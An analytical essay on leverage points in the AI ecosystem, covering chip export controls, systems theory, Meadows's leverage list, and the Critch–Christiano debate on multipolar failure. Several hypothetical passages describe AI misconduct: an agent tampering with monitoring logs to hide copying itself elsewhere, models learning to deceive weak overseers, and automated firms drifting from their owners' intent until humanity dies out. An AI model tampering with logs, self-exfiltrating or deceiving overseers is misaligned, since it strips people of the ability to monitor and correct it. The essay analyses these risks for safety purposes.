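# Whether one lever can move a complex system, and how to find the high-leverage nodes in the AI ecosystem

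## Systems, nodes and levers: what the dispute is about

Plans for making artificial intelligence (AI) go well often focus on one part of the industry. Some reformers would restrict the sale of specialised computer chips. Others would filter the data from which AI models learn, or rely on one careful laboratory or one well-drafted law. Systems thinkers, who study how the parts of a whole affect one another, object to all of these plans. They argue that the companies, machines, governments and users involved form a complex system, and that no single part of such a system governs the rest. The usual reply is that some parts affect the system much more than others, so a reformer with limited means should still look for the best one.

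Chips are the most familiar example. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued against selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He called chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and thought blocking them was perhaps the most important single action available. Three months later, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, argued instead that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Its reasons were that smugglers move chips through third countries, developers learn to do more with less computing power, and success depends increasingly on how widely a country puts AI to use.

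The two positions are closer than they sound. Amodei put the chip ban first in a list of five defences and tied it to the "next several years", when he expects powerful AI to arrive and China to still lag in making advanced chips. Chatham House denied that chips are a *permanent* chokepoint, meaning a node that a flow must pass through and that has no near-term substitute. Both would be right if a lever worked for four years but failed over fifteen, which could happen. They still disagree in part, because Chatham House also argued that smuggling and better algorithms have already weakened the controls. But nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is real until its terms are defined.

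### The vocabulary of systems

A system is a set of parts that affect one another, like a household in which one person staying up late keeps everyone else awake. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) takes its definition of a *complex* system from the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1962 of many parts that "interact in a non-simple way". Simon meant that someone who knows every part, and the laws governing how they interact, may still find it hard in practice to work out what the whole will do.

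A node is one actor, component or variable in a system, and it affects others or is affected by them. In a city's road network, for example, a junction is a node. A node can be an organisation, but it can also be a variable such as the price of a chip. A lever is a deliberate intervention at a node.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. In a reinforcing loop, the returning effect amplifies the original change, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In a balancing loop, the returning effect opposes the change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room gets too warm. AI has both kinds. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, described a reinforcing "cloud-model-data loop" in which large technology companies use their computing power and private data to build better models, and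 people's use of those models generates more data for training the next ones. The adaptation Chatham House described is a balancing loop, because scarce chips give engineers a reason to write more efficient algorithms, which need fewer chips.

Much of the dispute is about which kind of feedback loop surrounds a given node. Where balancing loops dominate, the rest of the system absorbs the push, often because other nodes take over the role of one that somebody has removed or constrained. Reinforcing loops can instead amplify a modest push, though possibly in a direction that nobody wanted.

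Delay is the time between a cause and its effect. People turn a shower tap too far, for example, because the hot water is slow to come. Delays make it hard to judge a lever's effect while there is still time to correct it. They also make it important when a lever is used. Kolt and colleagues compared AI regulation with border closures in a pandemic, which do the most good early, when officials know least, and may do very little once the disease has spread.

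Nonlinearity means that an effect is out of proportion to its cause. Cooling water by one degree changes almost nothing at ten degrees Celsius but turns it to ice at zero. Kolt and colleagues saw something similar in AI training. The standard measure of a model's error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Their early example is GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Its structure was similar to that of its predecessors, but its larger size let it pick up a new task from a few demonstrations.

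Emergence occurs when a whole system shows a pattern that none of its parts has or intends. *Complex systems are hard to control*, an essay on AI safety, gives the example of an ant colony, which finds food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules. A race between laboratories that would each prefer a slower pace would also be an emergent pattern, and reforming any one laboratory might not end it.

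### What the AI ecosystem consists of

The AI ecosystem is the set of chip makers, cloud providers, laboratories, models, datasets, deployers, users and governments that shape what AI does. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divided its productive core into five layers. The bottom layer is hardware, chiefly chips that can perform thousands of calculations at once. Cloud companies, the next layer, install these chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Another layer is training data, which includes text, images, audio and video. Developers use computing power and data to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own needs. The top layer is the applications that people use, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant. A coarser division is also common. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*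 (2026), for example, uses compute, data and models as the three core layers, with "compute" covering both the chips and the data centres.

The layers show little about which organisations depend on which. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) presents these dependencies as a network in which the nodes are organisations and the links are relationships between them. An organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its work on AI, whether directly or through intermediaries. In one chain from the paper's data, OpenAI provides models to Microsoft, and the Chinese company ByteDance gets access to them through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

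Chips, computing power and models mostly move downstream. Data move both ways, since specialist firms such as Scale AI prepare them for the laboratories and users produce more with every conversation. Money often moves in circles. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, the deal required Anthropic to use Amazon's cloud, so part of the money can return to Amazon as payment for computing power. Rules come from outside the supply chain. In October 2025 the British competition regulator gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which covers its AI search features and allows stricter regulation. Cen and colleagues pointed out that "upstream" and "downstream" lose their meaning within a closed circle of links, and that such circles are the ecosystem's feedback loops.

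The ecosystem can also be drawn with links that show oversight instead of supply. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay that applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI, puts an AI agent and its user at the bottom. Above them are the developer's research and monitoring teams, then the company's leadership, and at the top "society", meaning courts, regulators, insurers and the public.

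What "a single node" means depends on how an analyst draws the nodes. Cen and colleagues had to decide whether Google DeepMind, Google and Alphabet were three organisations or one, and they found no answer that would suit every purpose. The United States government is one node on a diagram of world politics, but several dozen agencies, courts and committees on a diagram of Washington. Someone who says that no single node governs AI is therefore being rather vague unless they also say what they count as a node.

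### Three claims that the objection runs together

"No single node governs the whole" can mean at least three things:

(a) No node determines the outcome alone.

(b) Nobody can steer the system reliably from one node.

(c) All nodes matter about equally.

Claim (a) is about causes, and it is nearly always true. *Engineering a safer world* states, "There's never a single 'root cause' of a disaster", because behind every explosion or crash is a network of people and procedures that could have prevented it. But the claim is only a weak objection to a plan that relies on one lever. A thermostat is one of many things that affect a room's temperature, along with the weather, the insulation, the number of people in the room and whether a window is open, yet the person who sets it still gets roughly the temperature they chose.

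Claim (b), which concerns prediction and response, is the serious objection to one-lever plans. *Complex systems are hard to control* lists firms, financial markets, ecosystems and the climate among the systems in which straightforward attempts at control have had unintended consequences, and predicts the same for modern AI. Redundancy is part of the reason, because when several parts can do the same job, an intervention against one of them changes little. Hendrycks (2024), in the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, likewise warned that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. But failures elsewhere give only a general reason for caution, since thermostats, vaccines and central banks also act on complex systems, with quite different rates of success. To refute a particular proposal, a critic has to identify the balancing loop or substitute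 that would undo it, and say how soon.

Claim (c) is a comparison, and hardly anyone defends it outright. A 2026 commentary from the Bennett School, a public-policy school at Cambridge, comes close when it describes international collaboration as keeping leverage "evenly" distributed across countries (the quotation marks are in the original). Neither of the other claims supports it. Kolt and colleagues described power cuts that bring down internet connections, which causes further power cuts, so that damage to a few nodes spreads far beyond them. A saboteur could not steer a country by switching off a substation, and could not foresee much of what would follow. Claim (b) holds in that case, but claim (c) is false, because switching off a street lamp would have no such effect. The substation is a single point of failure, a node whose breakdown stops the system whether or not anyone can use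 it to steer.

The distinction matters because people often conclude from "no single node governs the whole" that concentrating on one node is a mistake. Claim (a) does not justify that conclusion, though claim (c) nearly would if it were true. A better argument for spreading effort is that some levers may work well only in combination. Chatham House recommended limits on computing power, restrictions on the queries that users may run and checks on who reaches advanced models through the cloud, arguing that an adversary would find it much harder to evade all of them at once. Smith, Singleton and colleagues argued similarly that technical safety work will fall short if economic and geopolitical structures push the other way. These arguments concern how levers interact, and they are compatible with very large differences between nodes.

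### Leverage and full control

Leverage is the change in a chosen outcome per unit of effort spent at a node. Written out for an outcome Y, a time span T and a cost C:

leverage = (Y at time T with the lever − Y at time T without it) ÷ C

Anyone who uses the word has to supply everything on the right-hand side. Restricting chip sales may have high leverage over how many advanced chips a rival owns, less over how capable its best model is, and almost none over whether a small group misuses a model that anyone can already download. A claim that chips are "high-leverage" could refer to any of these outcomes unless it names one.

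The ranking of two levers can reverse depending on when their effects are measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two levers cost the same and are judged by how long they delay a dangerous capability. Measured after two years, an export ban has caused a delay of twelve months. Measured after eight years, the delay is only two months, because the target has built its own factories by then. An inspection treaty, which is slow to negotiate, causes a delay of one month when measured after two years and six months when measured after eight. The ban therefore has twelve times the treaty's leverage at two years but only a third of it at eight.

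People most often overlook what it takes to use a lever. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* repeats Sastry and colleagues' 2024 argument that compute is the "most governable node" of the supply chain because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and very few manufacturers produce it. Those are reasons to think that intervening there is easy, but they do not show that doing so has a large effect on safety. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds a stake in AI supply chains, observes that providers of training data have significant indirect influence over what happens downstream. Such influence makes a good lever only if somebody can use it without spending too much money or political goodwill, or causing too many harmful side effects.

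Leverage defined this way is hard to estimate for two reasons. First, in a nonlinear system it depends on how hard one pushes and on the system's current state, so a small trial may give a badly wrong estimate of a large programme's leverage. Second, nobody can observe the same system both with and without the lever, so every estimate rests on a constructed comparison. Lists of promising places to intervene, the best known of which is by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, are therefore hypotheses until someone tests them.

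Full control, an idea from engineering, is far more demanding. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) defines controllability as the ability to steer a system "to a desired final state in finite time". A system's state is the value of all its variables at a given moment, so full control means being able to bring all of them to any chosen values. A bath with only a hot tap offers leverage without full control. The tap can raise the temperature a lot, but it also raises the water level, and it cannot turn a deep, hot bath into a shallow, cool one. Adding a cold tap and a drain would give the bather nearly full control, but someone who only wants a warmer bath usually doesn't need them. Similarly, a government that wants to lower the chance of one kind of catastrophe does not need to set every variable in the AI ecosystem. A proof that nobody can fully control a network from one node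 therefore does not establish how much leverage that node offers, or whether someone could use it to steer a single outcome.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, and each is useful for a different question. Conceptual argument can establish which claims follow from which. Mathematical models can give the number of nodes needed for full control of a network of a given shape, provided that the network behaves as the equations assume. Diagrams and simulations drawn up by experts record which variables they believe are influential. Hazard analysis is a search for places where oversight could fail even though every part works as designed. Measurements of the supply chain show who depends on whom today, but not how quickly the dependents could find a substitute. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one small change, usually in a setting much simpler than the real world.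 Only real interventions by governments and laboratories show what happens once everybody else has had time to respond, but they are also the hardest to compare with what would otherwise have happened.

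## Arguments that no single node governs a system, and the reply that causes are unequal

The objection to one-lever plans is older than AI. Much of it comes from engineers and doctors who study accidents and came to distrust reports that blamed each disaster on one broken part or careless worker.

### The case against root causes

In December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the reaction released a cloud of gas that killed thousands of people. The simplest explanation is that a worker caused the leak by washing out some pipes without first inserting a metal disc to keep water out of the tank. But managers had already shut down the refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cold, and neither the scrubber for neutralising escaping gas nor the tower for burning it off was ready for use. In *Engineering a Safer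 World* (2012), Nancy Leveson concluded that if somebody had inserted the disc, something else would have set off an accident at the plant.

An investigator who works backwards from an explosion can always look for an earlier event. Leveson observed that investigators tend to stop at an event that looks familiar, that they know how to fix, or that lets them blame somebody convenient. The "root cause" in a report therefore depends partly on where the investigator stopped looking.

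Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied medical accidents, made a more general argument in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a list of eighteen short observations. Hospitals, power stations and airlines have many layers of defence, so a single failure seldom does much harm. Catastrophes happen when several small failures coincide, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook added that such systems always contain some faults and keep running anyway. Investigators will therefore find faults after any accident, and hindsight makes them look like obvious warnings, although many of the same faults were present when nothing went wrong.

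Cook's account leaves more room for single interventions than it seems to at first. If every one of the failures was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident. The difficulty is that the next accident may come from a different combination. Reliability engineers use the term "minimal cut set" for a combination of failures that is just enough to produce an accident. Imagine a plant with three of them: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of occurring in a given year, independently of the others. An accident needs A and at least one of the rest, so its yearly probability is

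0.1 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 2.7%

Halving the chance of A halves this figure, to about 1.4%, while halving the chance of B lowers it only to 2.3%. No failure in this plant can cause an accident alone, but halving the chance of A prevents more than three times as many accidents as halving the chance of B.

Real failures are seldom independent, however. If managers under pressure to save money let several defences decay at once, repairing one of them leaves the pressure in place. This is one reason Leveson considered safety culture the most important factor to fix. Safety culture is the shared attitudes with which an organisation weighs safety against its other aims. So Leveson, a leading critic of root causes, also ranks causes. She objects to searching for one event to blame, and that objection is compatible with looking for the best place to intervene.

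Researchers who apply this work to AI treat safety as a property of the whole system of agents, users, companies and regulators. They expect a loss of control over AI to unfold as a series of breaches. For example, an AI agent might tamper with the logs its developer uses to monitor it, so that nobody notices when it copies itself elsewhere. An AI system, unlike a chemical plant, could in principle influence the people at every level of oversight above it. That makes it risky to rely on any one safeguard, though some safeguards may still be far more valuable than others.

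### Contributing factors and the argument for diversification

A funder who accepts that many factors contribute to safety still has to decide where to put the money. Some AI safety researchers complain that their colleagues favour projects in which a technical method directly makes a future AI system safe. They want more attention to indirect influences, such as the safety culture of the machine-learning profession, the opinions of its leading researchers, and the supply of well-defined problems for newcomers. Nobody can run a randomised trial to learn which of these prevents human extinction, because no one would survive a failure to record it. The researchers therefore look for factors that have repeatedly mattered in other dangerous industries. This is reasonable, but the evidence is only as good as the analogy between those industries and AI.

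They advise diversifying. They point to the years when much of the safety community worked on reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, while the wider field concentrated on other forms of deep learning. Safety researchers were then late to study the models that became most important. Reinforcement learning has since become central to AI development again as a way to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who had committed entirely to either approach would have looked mistaken at some point.

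The researchers also appeal to finance, where investors spread their money across many assets. Critics reply that the analogy fails because investors have a reason to dislike variance that someone trying to prevent a catastrophe lacks. Large losses hurt investors more than equal gains help them, so they accept a lower average return in exchange for smaller swings. Suppose one research programme is certain to lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while another has an even chance of lowering it by 5 points or achieving nothing. The second lowers it by 2.5 points on average, so a cautious funder who chose the first would leave the world in slightly more danger.

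The objection removes only one reason for spreading effort. A field may gain less from its thousandth researcher than from its tenth, and people are better at some kinds of work than others. Trying several approaches also reveals which of them are promising. But if a safety method is useless until it is complete, returns may increase with effort, and then it is right to concentrate. The choice therefore depends mainly on how returns change with effort, which the comparison with finance cannot establish.

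A stronger argument for diversification is that safety factors may multiply. If technical methods have strength x, safety culture has strength y, and overall safety is x × y, then neglecting either one makes the product zero. With ten units of effort to divide, an even split gives 5 × 5 = 25, while a nine-to-one split gives only 9. But factors that multiply can still deserve unequal effort. If safety were x³ × y, the best split would be 7.5 units for technical methods and 2.5 for culture. The best split also depends on how much work other people have already done. If the factors in x × y start at 1 and 5 and a new donor can add three units, putting all three into the weaker factor gives 4 × 5 = 20, compared with about 16 for an even split. A community can therefore need many kinds of work even when a single donor does best by funding only one.

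*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) simulated students working towards a degree. Better teaching and looser regulations had modest effects alone, but much larger effects when combined with structural changes that stopped obstacles from accumulating. Some combinations backfired, keeping struggling students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout. The paper recommends looking for "structural amplifiers", interventions that make others more effective. An amplifier would be a high-leverage node, although its own effect might look small in a trial that changed nothing else. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about students and are not evidence about AI.

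### Why systems resist control

Claim (b), that nobody can reliably steer the system from one node, depends on some mechanism in the rest of the system that undoes or distorts a push.

Adaptation is one such mechanism. When a city builds a road to relieve congestion, the faster journeys attract new drivers until traffic is as bad as before. During parts of the Covid-19 pandemic, people relaxed when case numbers fell and took more care when they rose. This kept the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, close to 1 and made many policies less effective. Redundancy has a similar effect without anybody changing their habits much, as when drivers avoid a closed street by using the next one.

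Self-organisation creates a different problem, because order can arise without a controller. Nobody designed the culture of a profession, so a reformer can't ask any one person or office to change it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls some of these processes "agent-agnostic" because they would continue even if other people or machines took over the roles within them.

These mechanisms defeat some interventions more than others. A low dose of an antibiotic can leave the hardiest bacteria alive to multiply, whereas a sufficient dose kills them all. Some researchers apply the same reasoning to AI training. If a model's first overseers are easy to fool, it may learn small deceptions and improve them as oversight gets better. A model that faces competent overseers from the start would have to deceive them well at the first attempt, so it may never begin. If they are right, weak early oversight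 could do more harm than it appears to, and the same effort on oversight would achieve more if it came earlier.

Critics have called the general claim that complex systems are hard to control partly circular. If "complex" means "hard to understand and control", the claim adds very little. Herbert Simon's definition avoids most of this problem because it is about how hard it is to infer the behaviour of the whole from its parts, and people can control things whose behaviour they cannot infer. A cyclist, for example, cannot predict each wobble but stays upright by noticing and correcting it.

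The critics also object that the usual examples are single attempts that went wrong, whereas reformers normally try repeatedly, and each attempt yields information for the next. A list of failures also doesn't show what would have happened without the intervention. For example, the separation of powers in the United States has not prevented every abuse, but there might have been many more without it.

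Whether repeated attempts will work for AI depends on the harm. A company can correct a chatbot's rudeness over several versions, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and nobody could try again after human extinction. The claim that no single node can steer the system is therefore strongest for harms that are irreversible or that develop faster than anyone can respond.

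### What this means for regulators

Kolt and colleagues concluded from their comparison with pandemics that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence, for instance by tightening safety standards after interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The argument depends on damage growing faster than the burden of precautions. Damage that spreads through connected systems often multiplies with delay, while the burden of extra precautions often grows by a fixed amount. If damage starts at 1 unit and doubles every month, it reaches 32 after five months, while a precaution that adds a burden of 2 units a month has added only 10.

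The argument is weaker where damage does not spread. Kolt and colleagues therefore gave central importance to how connected an AI system is to other systems. A fault in an isolated program is less urgent than one in software that runs part of the power grid, so their advice depends on nodes being unequal. They also argued that oversight has to match the scale of the system it covers. People cannot check every decision made by a stock-trading tool that thousands of firms use, so automated checks may be necessary even though they have faults of their own.

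Their remaining recommendation is that rules should change as evidence arrives. The European Union's AI Act allows officials to amend certain provisions without rewriting the law, and the US standards agency, NIST, describes its framework for managing AI risk as a "living document". Kolt and colleagues noted that the frameworks they examined do not specify what evidence would trigger a change. They saw advantages in this, because nobody can foresee every contingency. But flexibility also makes a lever easier to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies broad discretion, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

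### Meadows's twelve places to intervene

Donella Meadows replied to the objection as a systems thinker. She was a lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used computer simulations of the world economy, and she accepted that systems have feedback loops, delays and unintended consequences. She still thought that some places in a system offer far more leverage than others. She listed nine in 1997 and extended the list to twelve in *Leverage Points* (1999). The table ranks the twelve as she did, from weakest to strongest.

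| Rank | Place to intervene | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | Tax rates, standards, thresholds and other quantities |
| 11 | Buffers | The size of reserves compared with what flows in and out |
| 10 | Physical structure | The layout of roads, factories and other stocks and flows |
| 9 | Delays | How slowly effects arrive compared with the pace of change |
| 8 | Balancing loops | How strong corrections are compared with the disturbances they oppose |
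| 7 | Reinforcing loops | How strongly growth leads to more growth |
| 6 | Information flows | Who can find out what |
| 5 | Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints |
| 4 | Self-organisation | The power to add or change the system's own structure |
| 3 | Goals | What the system as a whole works towards |
| 2 | Paradigm | The shared assumptions from which goals and rules arise |
| 1 | Transcending paradigms | The ability to hold any set of assumptions loosely |

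The EU AI Act has an example of the lowest place. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Changing that number would change how many models fall under the resulting duties, but not the duties themselves or anyone's reasons for obeying them.

The Act also contains a duty to report serious incidents, which belongs in the middle of the list because it changes who knows what. Meadows's example of an information flow was a 1986 American law that required factories to publish their emissions of toxic chemicals. By her account, emissions had fallen by 40% by 1990, although the law set no limits on them.

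Changing a laboratory's goal would be an intervention near the top. Managers who want above all to be first with each new capability have a reason to get around every testing rule, while those who want to release only what they can show to be safe may test even when no rule requires it.

Meadows recalled writing the first version of this list on a flip chart at a meeting about the new rules of world trade, because she was frustrated with the remedies people were proposing. She revised it after comments from other analysts and activists, but she did not derive the order from data. She called the list "a work in progress" and warned that almost any item could move up or down in a particular case. Numbers, for instance, become important when they cross a value that sets off something higher on the list. She also passed on her teacher Jay Forrester's observation that people often find a leverage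 point and then push it in the wrong direction.

Meadows also warned that systems resist change more strongly at the places higher on her list. This is a problem for the ranking, which is mostly based on the size of the effect and gives little information about the effort required. A paradigm could have an enormous effect and still be a poor lever because changing it takes so much work. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, added that the effort depends on who is acting. A policymaker can rewrite a rule much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better with a weaker lever within reach.

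### The evidence for Meadows's order

Murphy also complained that later authors had regrouped and extended the list without critiquing or validating it. No study since then appears to have compared all twelve places either. *Places to intervene in a model*, a conference paper, reports that the list remains largely absent from research on system modelling, the field from which it came. The paper used the twelve places to classify people's revisions to a simulation. Early revisions tended to be deep and later ones shallow, which interests modellers but reveals little about how to change real systems.

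There is better evidence about where people direct their attention. Meadows guessed that nearly all of it goes to numbers, the lowest category in her scheme. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* classified the actions in such plans by that scheme and put most of them, including staff training and help with losing weight, in the lowest category. This is consistent with her guess but does not show that the actions were ineffective. The classification is also debatable, since training could equally count as a change in who knows what.

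*Enhancing the transformative potential of sustainability innovations* found that projects aimed at the high places, by trying to change values and behaviour, had limited potential for large-scale change if they lacked concrete, easily implemented steps. Most of the promising projects combined high and low places. Researchers assessed this potential, which is weaker evidence than measured change. Still, it suggests that reading the list as advice to ignore the lower places may be a mistake.

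*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) simulated a bank that lends money and compared two interventions. They produced almost identical profits, but the one that changed the system's structure left borrowers in a fairer long-term position. The paper presented this as an example of the familiar principle that structural changes outlast changes to numbers. Measured by profit alone, however, the two interventions had about the same leverage.

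*Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) tested a mathematical measure of influence on Forrester's 1971 model of the world economy. The researchers picked four nodes with high scores and four with low scores, raised each by 10% in a separate run, and compared the resulting curves by eye. The high-scoring nodes changed the results much more. One of them, the normal rate of capital investment, is only a number and so belongs at the bottom of Meadows's list. Yet raising it changed the shape of the population curve. Population originally rose too far and then declined, but with more investment it swung up and down in shrinking waves.

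Meadows's warning about critical values could explain this result, but it also makes her ranking hard to refute, because a defender can reclassify any number that turns out to be powerful. The simulation is better support for her broader belief that nodes are unequal than for her ranking of them.

### Genes, matches and radio dials

In debating the role of genes, philosophers of biology have argued at length over whether causes that depend on one another must be equally important. In *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), Susan Oyama criticised the idea that genes contain a programme for building an organism. A gene does nothing without the machinery of a cell, and the organism also needs food, a suitable temperature and often parental care. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray developed this view in *Developmental Systems and Evolutionary Explanation* (1994). It became known as the parity thesis: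 genes are one resource among many, and no general principle gives them a privileged role. Its defenders accepted that different resources do different things, but denied that any of these differences separates genes from all the other resources.

Claim (a), that no node determines the outcome alone, is the uncontroversial part of this argument. In *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007), C. Kenneth Waters accepted it and still rejected parity. He distinguished potential from actual difference-makers. A variable X is a potential difference-maker for an outcome Y if changing X would change Y. It is an actual difference-maker in a given population if X varies there and that variation accounts for at least some of the variation in Y.

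A match needs both oxygen and striking to burn. If somebody strikes ten matches from a box of fifty, all surrounded by oxygen, striking accounts for the whole difference between the ten that burn and the forty that do not. If a machine instead strikes every match but only some are in chambers that contain air, oxygen accounts for the difference. Waters's criterion therefore gives a definite answer only for a stated population.

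He applied it to the copying of DNA into RNA, an early step in making proteins. In bacteria, the enzyme RNA polymerase copies every gene. The enzyme is indispensable, but differences in the DNA, not the enzyme, explain why RNA molecules have different sequences.

James Woodward proposed another criterion, causal specificity, in *Causation in Biology* (2010). A cause is specific to the extent that its different settings produce different effects. A radio's on/off switch and tuning dial are both necessary for hearing the news, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while the dial selects among many stations. DNA resembles the dial because its many possible sequences produce many different RNA molecules.

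Griffiths later helped to turn this idea into a measurement. Griffiths and colleagues, in *Measuring Causal Specificity* (2015), defined specificity as the amount of information that setting a cause gives about its effect:

specificity = Σ p(c) Σ p(e | c) log₂ [p(e | c) ÷ p(e)]

Here p(c) is the probability that somebody chooses setting c, p(e) is the overall probability of effect e, and p(e | c) is its probability under that setting. If all settings are equally likely and each reliably produces its own effect, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings. A switch with two positions then scores 1 bit, and a dial with eight stations scores 3 bits. One of the philosophers who had developed the parity thesis was now treating the relative importance of causes as measurable.

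So claim (c), that all nodes matter about equally, does not follow from claim (a). Every AI incident depends on chips, electricity, data, a model and usually a user. Suppose twenty laboratories use the same kind of chip, and ten of them test their models for dangerous abilities before release. If those ten have fewer serious incidents and are otherwise similar to the rest, testing is an actual difference-maker in that group and the kind of chip is not, even though every laboratory needed chips to train its models.

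Neither criterion is the same as leverage. The antibiotic rifampicin works by blocking RNA polymerase in bacteria. The enzyme explains none of the differences between one RNA molecule and another, and blocking it is crude, but a doctor who wants to kill the bacteria needs nothing more precise. Cutting off a developer's chips is similarly crude, since it hinders useful and dangerous models alike. Filtering the training data gives finer control over what a model learns, but may do little to slow its developer down. The better node depends on whether the aim is to stop something or to shape it. Waters's criterion is also limited as a guide to planning, because it concerns only variation that already exists, so a node that is the same everywhere may look unimportant only because nobody has changed it yet.

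Argument alone cannot settle which nodes in the AI ecosystem have the most leverage, or how unequal they are. To rank chips above safety culture, for instance, somebody would need to know how much culture varies between laboratories, how much that variation explains their safety records, and how hard it would be to change the culture. They would also need to know how quickly smuggling and more efficient algorithms make up for a shortage of chips.

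## The dispute over whether aligning each AI system would be enough

Most technical research on AI safety concerns one kind of node, the individual AI system. It usually aims at alignment, which means getting a system to do what the people it works for want. Some safety researchers deny that aligning every system would be enough to make the AI ecosystem as a whole serve people. They argue that competition could end in a catastrophe for which no single system, company or government is mainly to blame, and that fixing any one of them would not change the course of events. Others reply that nobody can describe such a catastrophe in detail without assuming that some of the systems are misaligned.

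### Processes that survive the loss of any member

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, since whoever is in front picks the route and the rest follow. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

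The group stays on course because stragglers hurry to catch up (a balancing loop) and anyone can lead (substitution). Critch thought that competition between companies works similarly. A company that slows down loses business, which pushes it to speed up again, and if it refuses, a rival takes its place. If so, reforming or closing one company would achieve little, but changing the terms on which they all compete might achieve a lot. He called such loops "points of leverage". He was therefore arguing against levers that act on a single agent, not claiming that all nodes matter equally.

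### The production web

Critch illustrated the idea with a story. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology firms use it to sell "management assistant" software. The software analyses a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can do nearly all their work, including settling disputes between staff.

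At the next step, companies that do not automate most of their decisions "begin to fall behind". Until then, each company had adopted the software because it wanted to. Now directors who would rather keep people in charge have to choose between that preference and staying in business, so competition overrides the company's own aims even though nobody has ordered it to automate.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, together with robotic factories, form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow. Regulators lose the records they would have audited. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm in court, and even the companies'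 directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too heavily to stop it. The web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones relax theirs or decline. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency are covering the planet with factories by the second year. All the versions end the same way. For Critch, this illustrates robustness, meaning that it does not matter which human institution falls behind first, provided that all of them eventually do. However, he chose the ending of every version, so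 the stories clarify the idea but are not evidence that the real economy contains such a process.

### Where the owners lose

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments below Critch's post. He argued that if each company's AI really served the shareholders, the company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and invest heavily, but the proceeds would belong to its shareholders, who could spend them on clean water or anything else they wanted. He asked at what point the owners would lose. If oxygen became scarce, an aligned system would work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories, and an aligned chief executive would have every reason to warn the board. He concluded that the story is dangerous only to the extent that the systems in it are misaligned. Critch's post partly supports him, since it describes the companies' true objectives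 as "large and opaque networks of parameters" that emerged from training.

Christiano also doubted that competition would punish people much for having human values. An owner who spends money on living well will fall behind one who reinvests everything, but only slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average owner saves 99% of income and one owner saves 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the loss is smaller still, at about a third:

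share kept = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

Under the same formula, people who keep saving at today's global rate, which Christiano put at 25%, would retain only about a thousandth of their original share, although they would be ten times richer than before. They would live comfortably but have almost no say in what the economy produced. People who own nothing at the start have no share to preserve.

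### Boards that cancel their meetings

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act more often without meeting first. The system warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch called this a failure of bargaining between the boards, because each system had followed its instructions.

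Christiano would not call such a system aligned. He considered a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want to be a standard example of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Another participant suggested that the rest may depend on how much effort the meetings take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, the system is nearly aligned and the main problem is the boards' haste. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the main problem is the system.

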